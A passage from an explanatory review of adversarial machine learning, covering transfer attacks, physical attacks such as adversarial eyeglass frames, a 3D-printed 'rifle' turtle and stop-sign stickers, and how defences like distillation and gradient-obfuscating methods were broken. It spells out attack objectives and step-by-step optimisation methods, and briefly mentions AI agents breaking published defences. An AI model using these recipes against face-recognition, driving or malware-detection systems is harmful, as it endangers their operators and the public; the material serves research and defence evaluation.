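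Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 pictures that no team had seen. They limited each change to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels, chosen at random for each batch. The attacks could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) sets out its attack. A single large step, as in FGSM, is too crude to fool even the source model reliably. Many small steps fool the source model very well but exploit its peculiarities, so the result transfers badly. The team took ten small steps and gave them momentum, adding each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones:

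gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (current gradient, scaled to unit size)

and moving each pixel according to the sign of the total. With μ at 1.0, a direction that keeps recurring builds up, while one that appears only briefly soon counts for little. They aimed the attack at eight networks together, much as Liu's team had done.

This attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. The best targeted attack produced its chosen label 40.2% of the time, but every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence. The Tsinghua team found that its targeted attacks did not transfer, so it aimed them at widely used networks, presumably hoping that other teams had built their defences on those.

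The defences looked strong on average but weak in the worst case. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winner, which cleaned each picture with a network trained on 14 kinds of attack. It classified 95.3% of all adversarial pictures correctly, but only 11.8% of those from the attack it handled worst. The best worst-case score, 53.6%, belonged to a defence that finished 24th. Kurakin and colleagues scored teams on the average and calculated the worst case afterwards, so the rules rewarded defences against typical attacks.

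Secrecy made a large difference too. The organisers' strongest baseline averaged 77.3%. It was a network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that had trained on adversarial examples made for several other models. The network was published after the first round, so competitors could compute attacks on it directly, and its worst score was 1.9%.

Attackers soon improved on the winning entry. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports a success rate of 73.0% against three of the top defences and several baselines, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the next year's contest, which had different rules. Defences returned only a label, and the organisers scored them by the size of the change needed to fool them, with no fixed ε.

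### A threat and a clue

For security researchers, transfer answered the objection that an attacker wouldn't have the model's weights. Kurakin's team listed it as one reason to worry about adversarial examples. They also argued that similar weaknesses could one day let someone take control of very powerful AI systems, which made robustness part of AI safety as well. Unlike safety arguments about accidents, this one involves an attacker.

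The threat was real, but its size depended on the attacker's goal. Someone who needed a photograph to receive one particular label out of a thousand could not count on transfer and might need many queries. Someone trying to get malware past a detector had an easier task. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that when there are only two labels, any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants.

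Others read the same experiments as evidence about learning. Brendel's team mentioned both interests, and valued adversarial examples partly because they expose the gap between human and machine perception. If two networks trained on no pictures in common make the same mistake, the cause is probably in the data or the training method. A 2019 theory traced such shared mistakes to predictive but fragile patterns that different models all learn. The measurements by Tramèr's team fit the broader idea that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, since the models' decision boundaries were close together in harmless directions as well as adversarial ones.

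However, an example that fools one vulnerable model does not always fool another. Tramèr's team showed this with an altered version of the MNIST digits. A linear model and a quadratic model could both learn the task, and both could be fooled, but the examples made for one did not fool the other. The team concluded that a defence might block transferred examples even if the model remained vulnerable to a direct attack.

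## Do real attackers need small perturbations?

In most of the image experiments so far, the attacker set the exact value of every pixel the model received. Someone trying to fool a car or a security camera controls only an object in front of the lens, and a change of a few brightness levels might be lost to printing, lighting or camera noise. Even if the change survives, the attacker may not need anything so subtle if a sticker or a disguise would work.

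### Printed photographs and spectacle frames

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* tested whether adversarial perturbations survive printing and photography. The researchers printed ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped results to Inception-v3, the network they had attacked. The table shows the network's accuracy with ε at 16 brightness levels, on about 100 randomly chosen pictures per attack.

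| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

FGSM remained fully effective when the images were printed and photographed, while the attack that worked best on image files lost most of its effect. The researchers explained that taking many small steps produces a finely balanced pattern, which printing and photography disturb. They also tested pictures that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence on the computer. After printing and photographing, the network classified only 5.1% of the FGSM pictures correctly, compared with 87.5% of those made with the least-likely-label attack. A confident error on the computer therefore did not reliably predict an error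 on paper.

They had not tried to make the changes survive being photographed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the set-up with attacks that calculate the loss from the network's output on the photographed print. With perturbation limits between 2 and 16 levels, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Small perturbations can therefore survive being photographed, at least when the camera faces a flat page.

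In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues could fool a face-recognition network every time on a computer by changing the pixels of a face by 1.7 levels on average. But nobody can repaint a real face that precisely, and printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 levels on average. So they gave up on invisible changes and put the pattern on a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture and cost $0.22 to print. They wanted bystanders to see the frames without suspecting anything.

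With X for a set of photographs of the wearer, r for the pattern on the frames and t for the person to impersonate, they solved

minimise over r: [ sum over x in X of L(x + r, t) ] + κ₁ · (roughness of r) + κ₂ · (unprintability of r)

The sum favours a pattern that works on many photographs of the wearer. The roughness term penalises sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to lose, and the last term penalises colours the printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these two penalties.

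Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They attacked two networks that they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In five of six trials, the wearer avoided recognition in at least 97% of photographs. In the sixth, the wearer needed larger frames and avoided recognition in 80%. Impersonating a randomly chosen person worked at least 87% of the time in four trials and about 16% of the time in the other two. In one trial, a 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photographs, but this dropped to 48% when the system required a minimum confidence to accept a match.

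### Does movement protect a car?

A car sees a road sign from changing distances and angles. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this would defeat the attacks of the time. They altered pictures of stop signs, changing pixel values by up to 51 levels in the one-step attack, then printed the pictures and photographed them for YOLO, a widely used object detector. At half a metre, YOLO found 29% of the signs altered by a many-step attack and 65% of the unaltered ones. At a metre and a half, the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect.

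They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misidentified the altered signs, though it labelled one a sports ball in two frames. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would still stop. They added that if nobody could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

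These results supported a weaker claim than the paper's title. At a metre and a half, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections left to disrupt. One set of patterns, made for a different network, became more effective with distance. YOLO detected signs with those patterns 70% as often as unaltered ones at half a metre, but only 23% as often at a metre and a half. All the attacks had optimised the pattern for a single fixed view.

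OpenAI published a reply within about a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He had a picture of a cat that Inception-v3 labelled "desktop computer", and enlarging it by 0.2% was enough to bring back "tabby cat". His remedy was to include the changes of view in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, extended the method to solid objects. Let x be the colours on an object's surface, x′ the altered colours, and v a viewing condition, meaning a particular distance, angle and lighting. The attacker then looks for

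maximise over x′ the average, over random v, of [ log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

Here v(x′) is the picture that the camera would take, P(t | v(x′)) is the probability that the network gives the attacker's label t to that picture, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of viewing conditions at random. For solid objects the team used 40 at a time.
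2. Render the object under each one. For a fixed view, each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the surface is easy to compute.
3. Average the gradients over the batch, and adjust the surface colours slightly in that direction.
4. Repeat with a batch that includes new views.

A pattern that works from only one angle scores badly, because most of the views in each batch are from other angles.

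The team 3D-printed a turtle with colours chosen to make Inception-v3 label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network labelled it "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times, and labelled it correctly twice. It labelled a baseball designed to look like an espresso as "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs, and correctly in 10. The team chose both target labels at random. They also found that a pattern needs larger changes to work from a wider range of viewpoints, so an attacker who wants reliability generally has to accept a more noticeable pattern.

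*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the Michigan stop sign. The team averaged in a similar way, partly over real photographs of signs, and confined the change to patches that resemble graffiti. The stickers were black and white, although *Communications of the ACM* described them as brightly coloured. From 15 fixed positions up to 40 feet away, the network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. The margin was sometimes thin, as at one position five feet away, where the network gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% and "stop" 31%. The team then filmed the sign with a phone on a car approaching from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph. The network gave the false label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

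The researchers had trained the network themselves, knew its weights, and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the network mislabeled the sign 90% of the time and gave the specific label the researchers intended 70% of the time.

Lu's team objected to the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Michigan team's videos. Both found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. A classifier receives a picture that is already mostly sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a street scene and draw a box around it. Its boxes are imprecise, so the pattern appears shifted and rescaled inside them. Close cropping also removes much of the effect of distance and angle, which the drive was meant to test. Lu's team claimed only that nobody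 had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

That changed within months, when the sticker team's reply on Robohub described a new pattern that made YOLO miss a real stop sign in almost every frame of a video and also fooled Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017) also reports successful attacks. Lu's team had been right about the attacks they tested, but wrong to expect movement to offer much protection against an attacker who planned for it. None of these experiments tested a car's complete driving system, which might also use maps or other sensors.

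### Five kinds of freedom

The frames and stickers worked even though they were in plain view, which raises the question of why so many defence papers limited the attacker to changes that people can hardly see. Gilmer and colleagues addressed this question in 2018 by classifying attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None that the authors found compelling |
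| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, walking past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

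In the first two rows, someone other than the attacker chooses the starting input. In the other rows, the attacker can build an input from scratch, so measuring its distance from an original makes little sense.

Gilmer's team looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. They accepted that a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny, and Sharif's team wanted inconspicuous eyeglass frames for the same reasons. But if a subtle attack fails, the attacker can try a more obvious one or start from a different picture. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can crop the video noticeably to evade copyright detection, because the viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate the crop.

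They then considered the examples that defence papers had used. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and against every model. Someone who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it risks having a person review the photograph, and would do better to use a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well. A forger who tricks a cash machine into reading a larger sum on a cheque gains little, because the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the image and the amount disagree.

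The ε limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most pictures it is a large change in the usual norms. Other changes of the same measured size are obvious.

### The test set attack

In an even simpler attack, which Gilmer's team call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, since none was perfect on unaltered pictures, and many were more vulnerable than an undefended model because they had lowered accuracy on such pictures.

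Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 87% (these figures are invented). An attacker who submits random pictures then needs about 8 attempts on average to find an error, down from 20. The chance of at least one error in five attempts rises from 23% to 50%. The paper describes people doing much the same with Not Hotdog, a phone app that says whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users posted its mistakes on Twitter, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

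Searching for an input that the model already misclassifies is useful only to an attacker who can choose among many inputs. A spammer can write a thousand drafts and send whichever one gets past the filter, but this approach doesn't help someone who needs the model to misread a particular stop sign.

Some attackers must keep an input's content but may otherwise change it freely. To study this case, Gilmer's team attacked the strongest MNIST defence of the time, a network that Mądry's team had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had yet broken it within that limit. When Gilmer's team ignored the limit and altered only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle and position, trying new lines until one fooled the network. This attack needed no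 access to the network's weights or training data and took a median of six queries.

The authors didn't find the first result surprising, and neither result contradicts what Mądry's team had claimed. A line across a digit is far outside the permitted range of changes, and a range wide enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits. The experiment shows that the defence gives little protection once an attacker goes outside the permitted range. A social-media company trying to block prohibited pictures would face this kind of attacker, who only needs to keep the picture recognisable.

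Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reported in 2018 that the best solutions amounted to training directly on the score and did not seem to carry over. The paper therefore advised researchers either to name a realistic attacker or to present their work as a contribution to machine learning, without making claims about security.

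### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-authored the paper but disagreed with part of its argument, and the paper includes a separate section on his view. His co-authors argued that a classifier that misclassifies a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought that this volume is usually irrelevant and that, for security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by many models.

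His example was FGSM. For a given ε, it turns each image into exactly one altered image, and these altered images together take up no volume in the space of possible inputs. Yet most undefended models misclassify them, and an attacker knows how to find them. So a model could make errors in only a tiny fraction of the input space and still be easy to attack.

He also objected to judging a model by ordinary test pictures alone. That assumes that no attacker will ever appear, which he considered too optimistic in most cases, while judging it by adversarial examples alone assumes that one is always present. He wanted researchers to estimate the real mixture. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, a model's expected error is

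(1 − p) · (error on ordinary inputs) + p · (error under attack)

A defence that adds a to the error on unattacked inputs and takes b off the error under attack is worth having when p, the share of inputs that attackers supply, is greater than a / (a + b). In the invented example above, a is 8 percentage points. If the defence also cut the error under attack from 100% to 55%, b would be 45 points, and the defence would be worth having once attackers supplied more than about 15% of inputs.

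The paper includes a real comparison of this kind for adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. A network trained this way beat an undefended network if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A network trained by the Mądry team's method was never the best choice. These results depend on the test attack, which took ten steps within a fixed ε. If a stronger attack caused more errors in the defended network, the 7.1% threshold would rise.

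Goodfellow's argument answers the test set attack well, because an error that turns up once in twenty random pictures is less useful to many attackers than one they can produce on demand. But it doesn't show that the change has to be small. The stickers and the random lines were also easy to produce, and knocking over a stop sign is easy too. His case for small perturbations in particular was that they can reveal something basic about deep networks, which may later help with security.

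### What attackers of deployed systems do

Several of the attacks that Gilmer's team described were already happening. Spammers hid their text in images and misspelled the words that filters looked for, and video pirates cropped films or pointed a camera at a television screen. Neither group needed its changes to be imperceptible.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and that it remained unclear how the usual small-perturbation test applied to deployed vision systems. In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry published a position paper titled "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could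 not identify anyone who had computed gradients to attack a real system.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and aren't meant to query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely. The paper considers blind changes the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the model and no queries. Its argument against resource-intensive defences relies on this claim, so it may be biased.

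Gradients can still make an attack more efficient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a working malware detector, using the gradient to choose which parts of a file to change. The paper acknowledges that a real adversary might instead use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping whichever works best. It models that adversary with the same search without the gradient.

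This evidence comes mostly from network security and malware, and has little bearing on cars or cameras. The failure to find an attacker who uses gradients is also hard to interpret, because someone who evades a detector has no reason to announce it, and the victim may see only a file that got through.

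## Do defences survive an attacker who knows them?

Even if real attackers rarely compute gradients, researchers need gradients to test a defence, because a robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the search for errors used to measure it. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers repeatedly reported excellent results for defences that then failed against adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed with a specific defence in mind.

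### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, who also devised the saliency-map attack, proposed the best-known early defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They adapted distillation, a method of training a small network to imitate a large one. In their version the two networks have the same design, and the aim is to make the output change little when the picture changes slightly.

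A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Two labels with logits of 5 and 0 get 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 1, but about 51% and 49% at a temperature of 100. Defensive distillation works as follows:

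1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The probabilities contain information about which labels resemble each other, and Papernot's team argued that this stops the second network from fitting individual pictures too tightly. They tested the defence with their saliency-map attack, which could change up to 112 values in each picture. On MNIST, the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by no more than 1.37 percentage points.

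The gradients the attack relied on had almost disappeared. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

### Hiding the gradient

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a less favourable explanation. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence, so the logits in the example above would be 500 and 0. When the temperature goes back to 1, the losing label's probability becomes about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. They measured an average combined logit size of 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one.

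The saliency-map attack had failed for this reason, since Papernot's team had computed it from the probabilities. Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient would have been enough to make the L-BFGS attack of 2013 work again. The same change did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Distillation was therefore a case of gradient masking, which OpenAI illustrated in 2017 with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier stops reporting probabilities, such as 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat", and reports only the most likely label, "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. But the classifier still misclassifies the same pictures as cats, and the attacker can find them with a substitute model.

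### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also built a stronger attack, which became a standard test for new defences. For a picture x and a chosen wrong label t, its ℓ2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( [largest Zᵢ(x′) among the other labels] − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Here Z stands for the logits. The difference in f is the largest logit among the other labels minus the logit for t, so it is positive until the network classifies the input as t. With κ at 0, the attack stops pushing towards t as soon as t has the largest logit. A larger κ makes it continue until t's logit leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake.

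The attack resembles the 2013 search, but its success depended heavily on the choice of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on undefended networks. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target labels, the version above succeeded every time, while the same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded only 44% of the time. Probabilities barely change near the original picture and then change abruptly. The slope of one probability-based version was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c could work well at both points.

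Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Cutting off illegal values after each step can disrupt the optimiser or leave it stuck, so the attack searches over a new variable w instead:

x + δ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a legal picture and the attacker can use any standard optimiser.

The remaining choice is c, which sets how much weight the attack gives to producing a wrong label relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked by repeatedly narrowing the range. When comparing versions of f, they tried 20 values of c for each picture, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

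Their attack produced the chosen label on distilled networks in 100% of attempts. For a random target label, distillation raised the average ℓ2 size of the change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Although the CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, a change of 0.60 spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values is still less than three brightness levels per value. Papernot's team had found that higher temperatures gave better protection, but temperature made no difference to the size of the change the new attack needed on MNIST.

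Distillation did not stop transfer either. Examples made for an ordinary network with κ at 40 nearly always fooled the distilled one as well.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods from seven papers against three attackers. One did not know there was a detector, another knew everything about it, and the third knew how it was trained but not its parameters.

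Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. One detector examined the internal layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and the saliency-map attack. It caught only 81% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

One detector used principal component analysis, which describes pictures by their main patterns of variation, to find adversarial examples on MNIST. It worked because the pixels at the edge of an MNIST picture are nearly always black, and typical attacks brightened them slightly. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker could avoid detection by restricting the changes to the main patterns.

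Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who knows the detector. They combined the classifier and detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as an extra label, and searched for an image that the function would give the chosen wrong label. Against a detector based on a second neural network, this attack succeeded every time on MNIST and needed changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

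The strongest of the ten methods ran the network many times with random units switched off and rejected pictures on which the answers varied. The first adaptive attack on it mostly failed. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, and a less persistent tester might have stopped there and reported a working defence. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a badly behaved loss function. They replaced it with an average over many fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and the attack's success rate rose to 98%. The changes had to be about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see them, and Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one they had not completely broken.

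### Three ways to lose a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR that year that claimed to withstand a white-box attack but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Obfuscated gradients take three forms, and each calls for a different attack technique.

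**Shattered gradients.** Some defences process the picture in a way that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was. The remedy is to run the defended network normally to get its answer, but to compute the gradient as if the awkward step were a similar, smooth function. If a step g only cleans up the picture, as JPEG compression does, then g(x) is close to x and the attacker can leave g out of the gradient:

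∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ the gradient of f at the point g(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little.

Other defences produce **stochastic gradients** by making random choices each time they classify a picture, so a gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. One such defence resized every picture by a random amount and added random padding. Its designers had said that attacking a larger range of these random patterns was computationally impossible. Athalye and his co-authors averaged the gradient over random draws, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, and cut the network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

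**Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences run a long optimisation loop on the picture before classifying it. The loop acts like an extremely deep network, so a gradient computed back through it shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. An attacker can avoid this by changing variables. Suppose the loop g replaces any picture with the closest one that a picture-generating network h could produce. The attacker searches only among pictures x = h(z), which the loop leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack then needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

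The table gives each defence's accuracy under the new attacks, with the perturbation limit its own paper used. The first seven figures exclude adversarial training, which some papers also combined with their method.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Test pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the picture | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
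| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Switching off random units | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture towards more probable ones) | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (substitutes a generated picture) | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
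| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues reported breaking six defences completely and a seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The change of variables would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the real one finds the closest generated picture only roughly, and this disrupted the attack. They used the approximate gradient instead, and that attack succeeded 45% of the time.

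The two defences that held both train on adversarial examples. One was the PGD method from Mądry's team. The other was cascade adversarial training, which adds examples made for an earlier model. Its paper had claimed only 16% accuracy, against perturbations about half the size allowed for the other CIFAR-10 defences.

Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

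Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

None of these should happen if the attack is working properly. A white-box attacker, for instance, can do anything a black-box attacker can. Yet the thermometer encoding paper reported 67% accuracy against transferred examples and 80% against its own white-box attack, which already showed that the white-box attack was too weak.

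### Weak attacks and true risk

At about the same time, a DeepMind team reached similar conclusions while thinking about catastrophic failures. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had in mind uses where even one such failure is unacceptable. They wanted to know a model's average loss under the worst permitted changes, L, but a test can only measure its loss under some particular attack, L̂. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

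obscurity = L − L̂

A defence can improve its score either by lowering the true risk or by making errors harder for the attack used to test it to find, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

To tell the two apart, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. Like the query attack by Ilyas's team, it compares the effects of opposite random changes to the whole picture. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%.

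An existing attack, PGD, broke the denoiser that had won the 2017 competition. The denoiser scored 75% on ImageNet pictures altered by at most 2 brightness levels to fool the undefended classifier. When the team ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%.

Adversarial training again held up. A network trained with PGD was 47% accurate under a gradient attack and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack had failed on only 0.2% of pictures. Two very different searches found nearly the same errors, which is good evidence, though not proof, that few others remained within the limit. The result does not cover all adversarial training, since earlier work had shown that training on one-step attacks can mask a network's gradients.

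### Bad tests or a badly posed problem?

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were soon shown to be wrong, which they blamed largely on the difficulty of evaluating security. Many designers had tested their defences only against existing attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues put more of the blame on how researchers had defined the problem. They described a "cycle of falsification" and attributed it partly to unclear rules about who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train a detector on examples of its output, but if the defender commits first, the attacker can design around the detector. They thought clearer rules might have prevented the dispute over detection.

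Their other explanation was that finding the worst perturbation within ε is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. When researchers rank defences by a number they cannot compute, later attacks are likely to overturn many of the claims.

Unclear rules about what an attacker could do explain only some of the failures. Several detectors did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about them, and Athalye's team tested each defence under the rules set out in its own paper. The mathematical argument is stronger, but it applies equally to every defence, so it can't explain why the score for adversarial training with PGD hardly moved while the others collapsed. A defence's robustness could be estimated reliably if its gradients were usable and somebody tried hard to break it.

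More realistic rules would make the results more relevant but no easier to obtain, because an attacker who can submit any recognisable picture has far more options than one who must stay within ε.

The record therefore supports testing defences with security methods, whatever the motive for building them. Uesato's team needed a strong adversary to estimate the risk of catastrophic failure, even in a system that nobody would ever attack.

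### Evaluation since 2018

By 2020 adaptive attacks had become the standard test of a defence, but researchers often carried them out badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one has to be tailored to its target.

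*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) automated a more modest test. Its AutoAttack runs two improved versions of PGD and two other attacks, all with fixed settings, and counts a picture as robust only if it survives all four. It uses different kinds of attack because some classifiers resist one kind almost completely but are still vulnerable to another. Fixing the attacks and their settings prevents a designer from choosing a weak attack or tuning it badly, but a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

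The RobustBench leaderboard partly makes up for this. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covers more than 120 defended models and lists the best known accuracy figure for each beside its AutoAttack score, so a specially designed attack can correct the standard result.

Language models may eventually do some of the work of designing attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without help. The agent that did best on simplified, homework-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real ones. An agent using a stronger language model broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones. These March 2025 scores are a poor guide to later models, but the gap between simplified and real defences shows that much of the difficulty lay in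 researchers' actual code.

In February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues still considered robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved and many evaluations not rigorous enough (*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). They expected defences for language models to be even harder to test, because a harmful answer is harder to define than a wrong label and the attacker can write almost anything.

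## Can training or proof secure the worst case?

Athalye's team attacked nine defences in 2018, and only the two based on adversarial training held up. Early versions of adversarial training had failed before then.

### Training on one-step attacks

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and FGSM examples, so that each picture contributed

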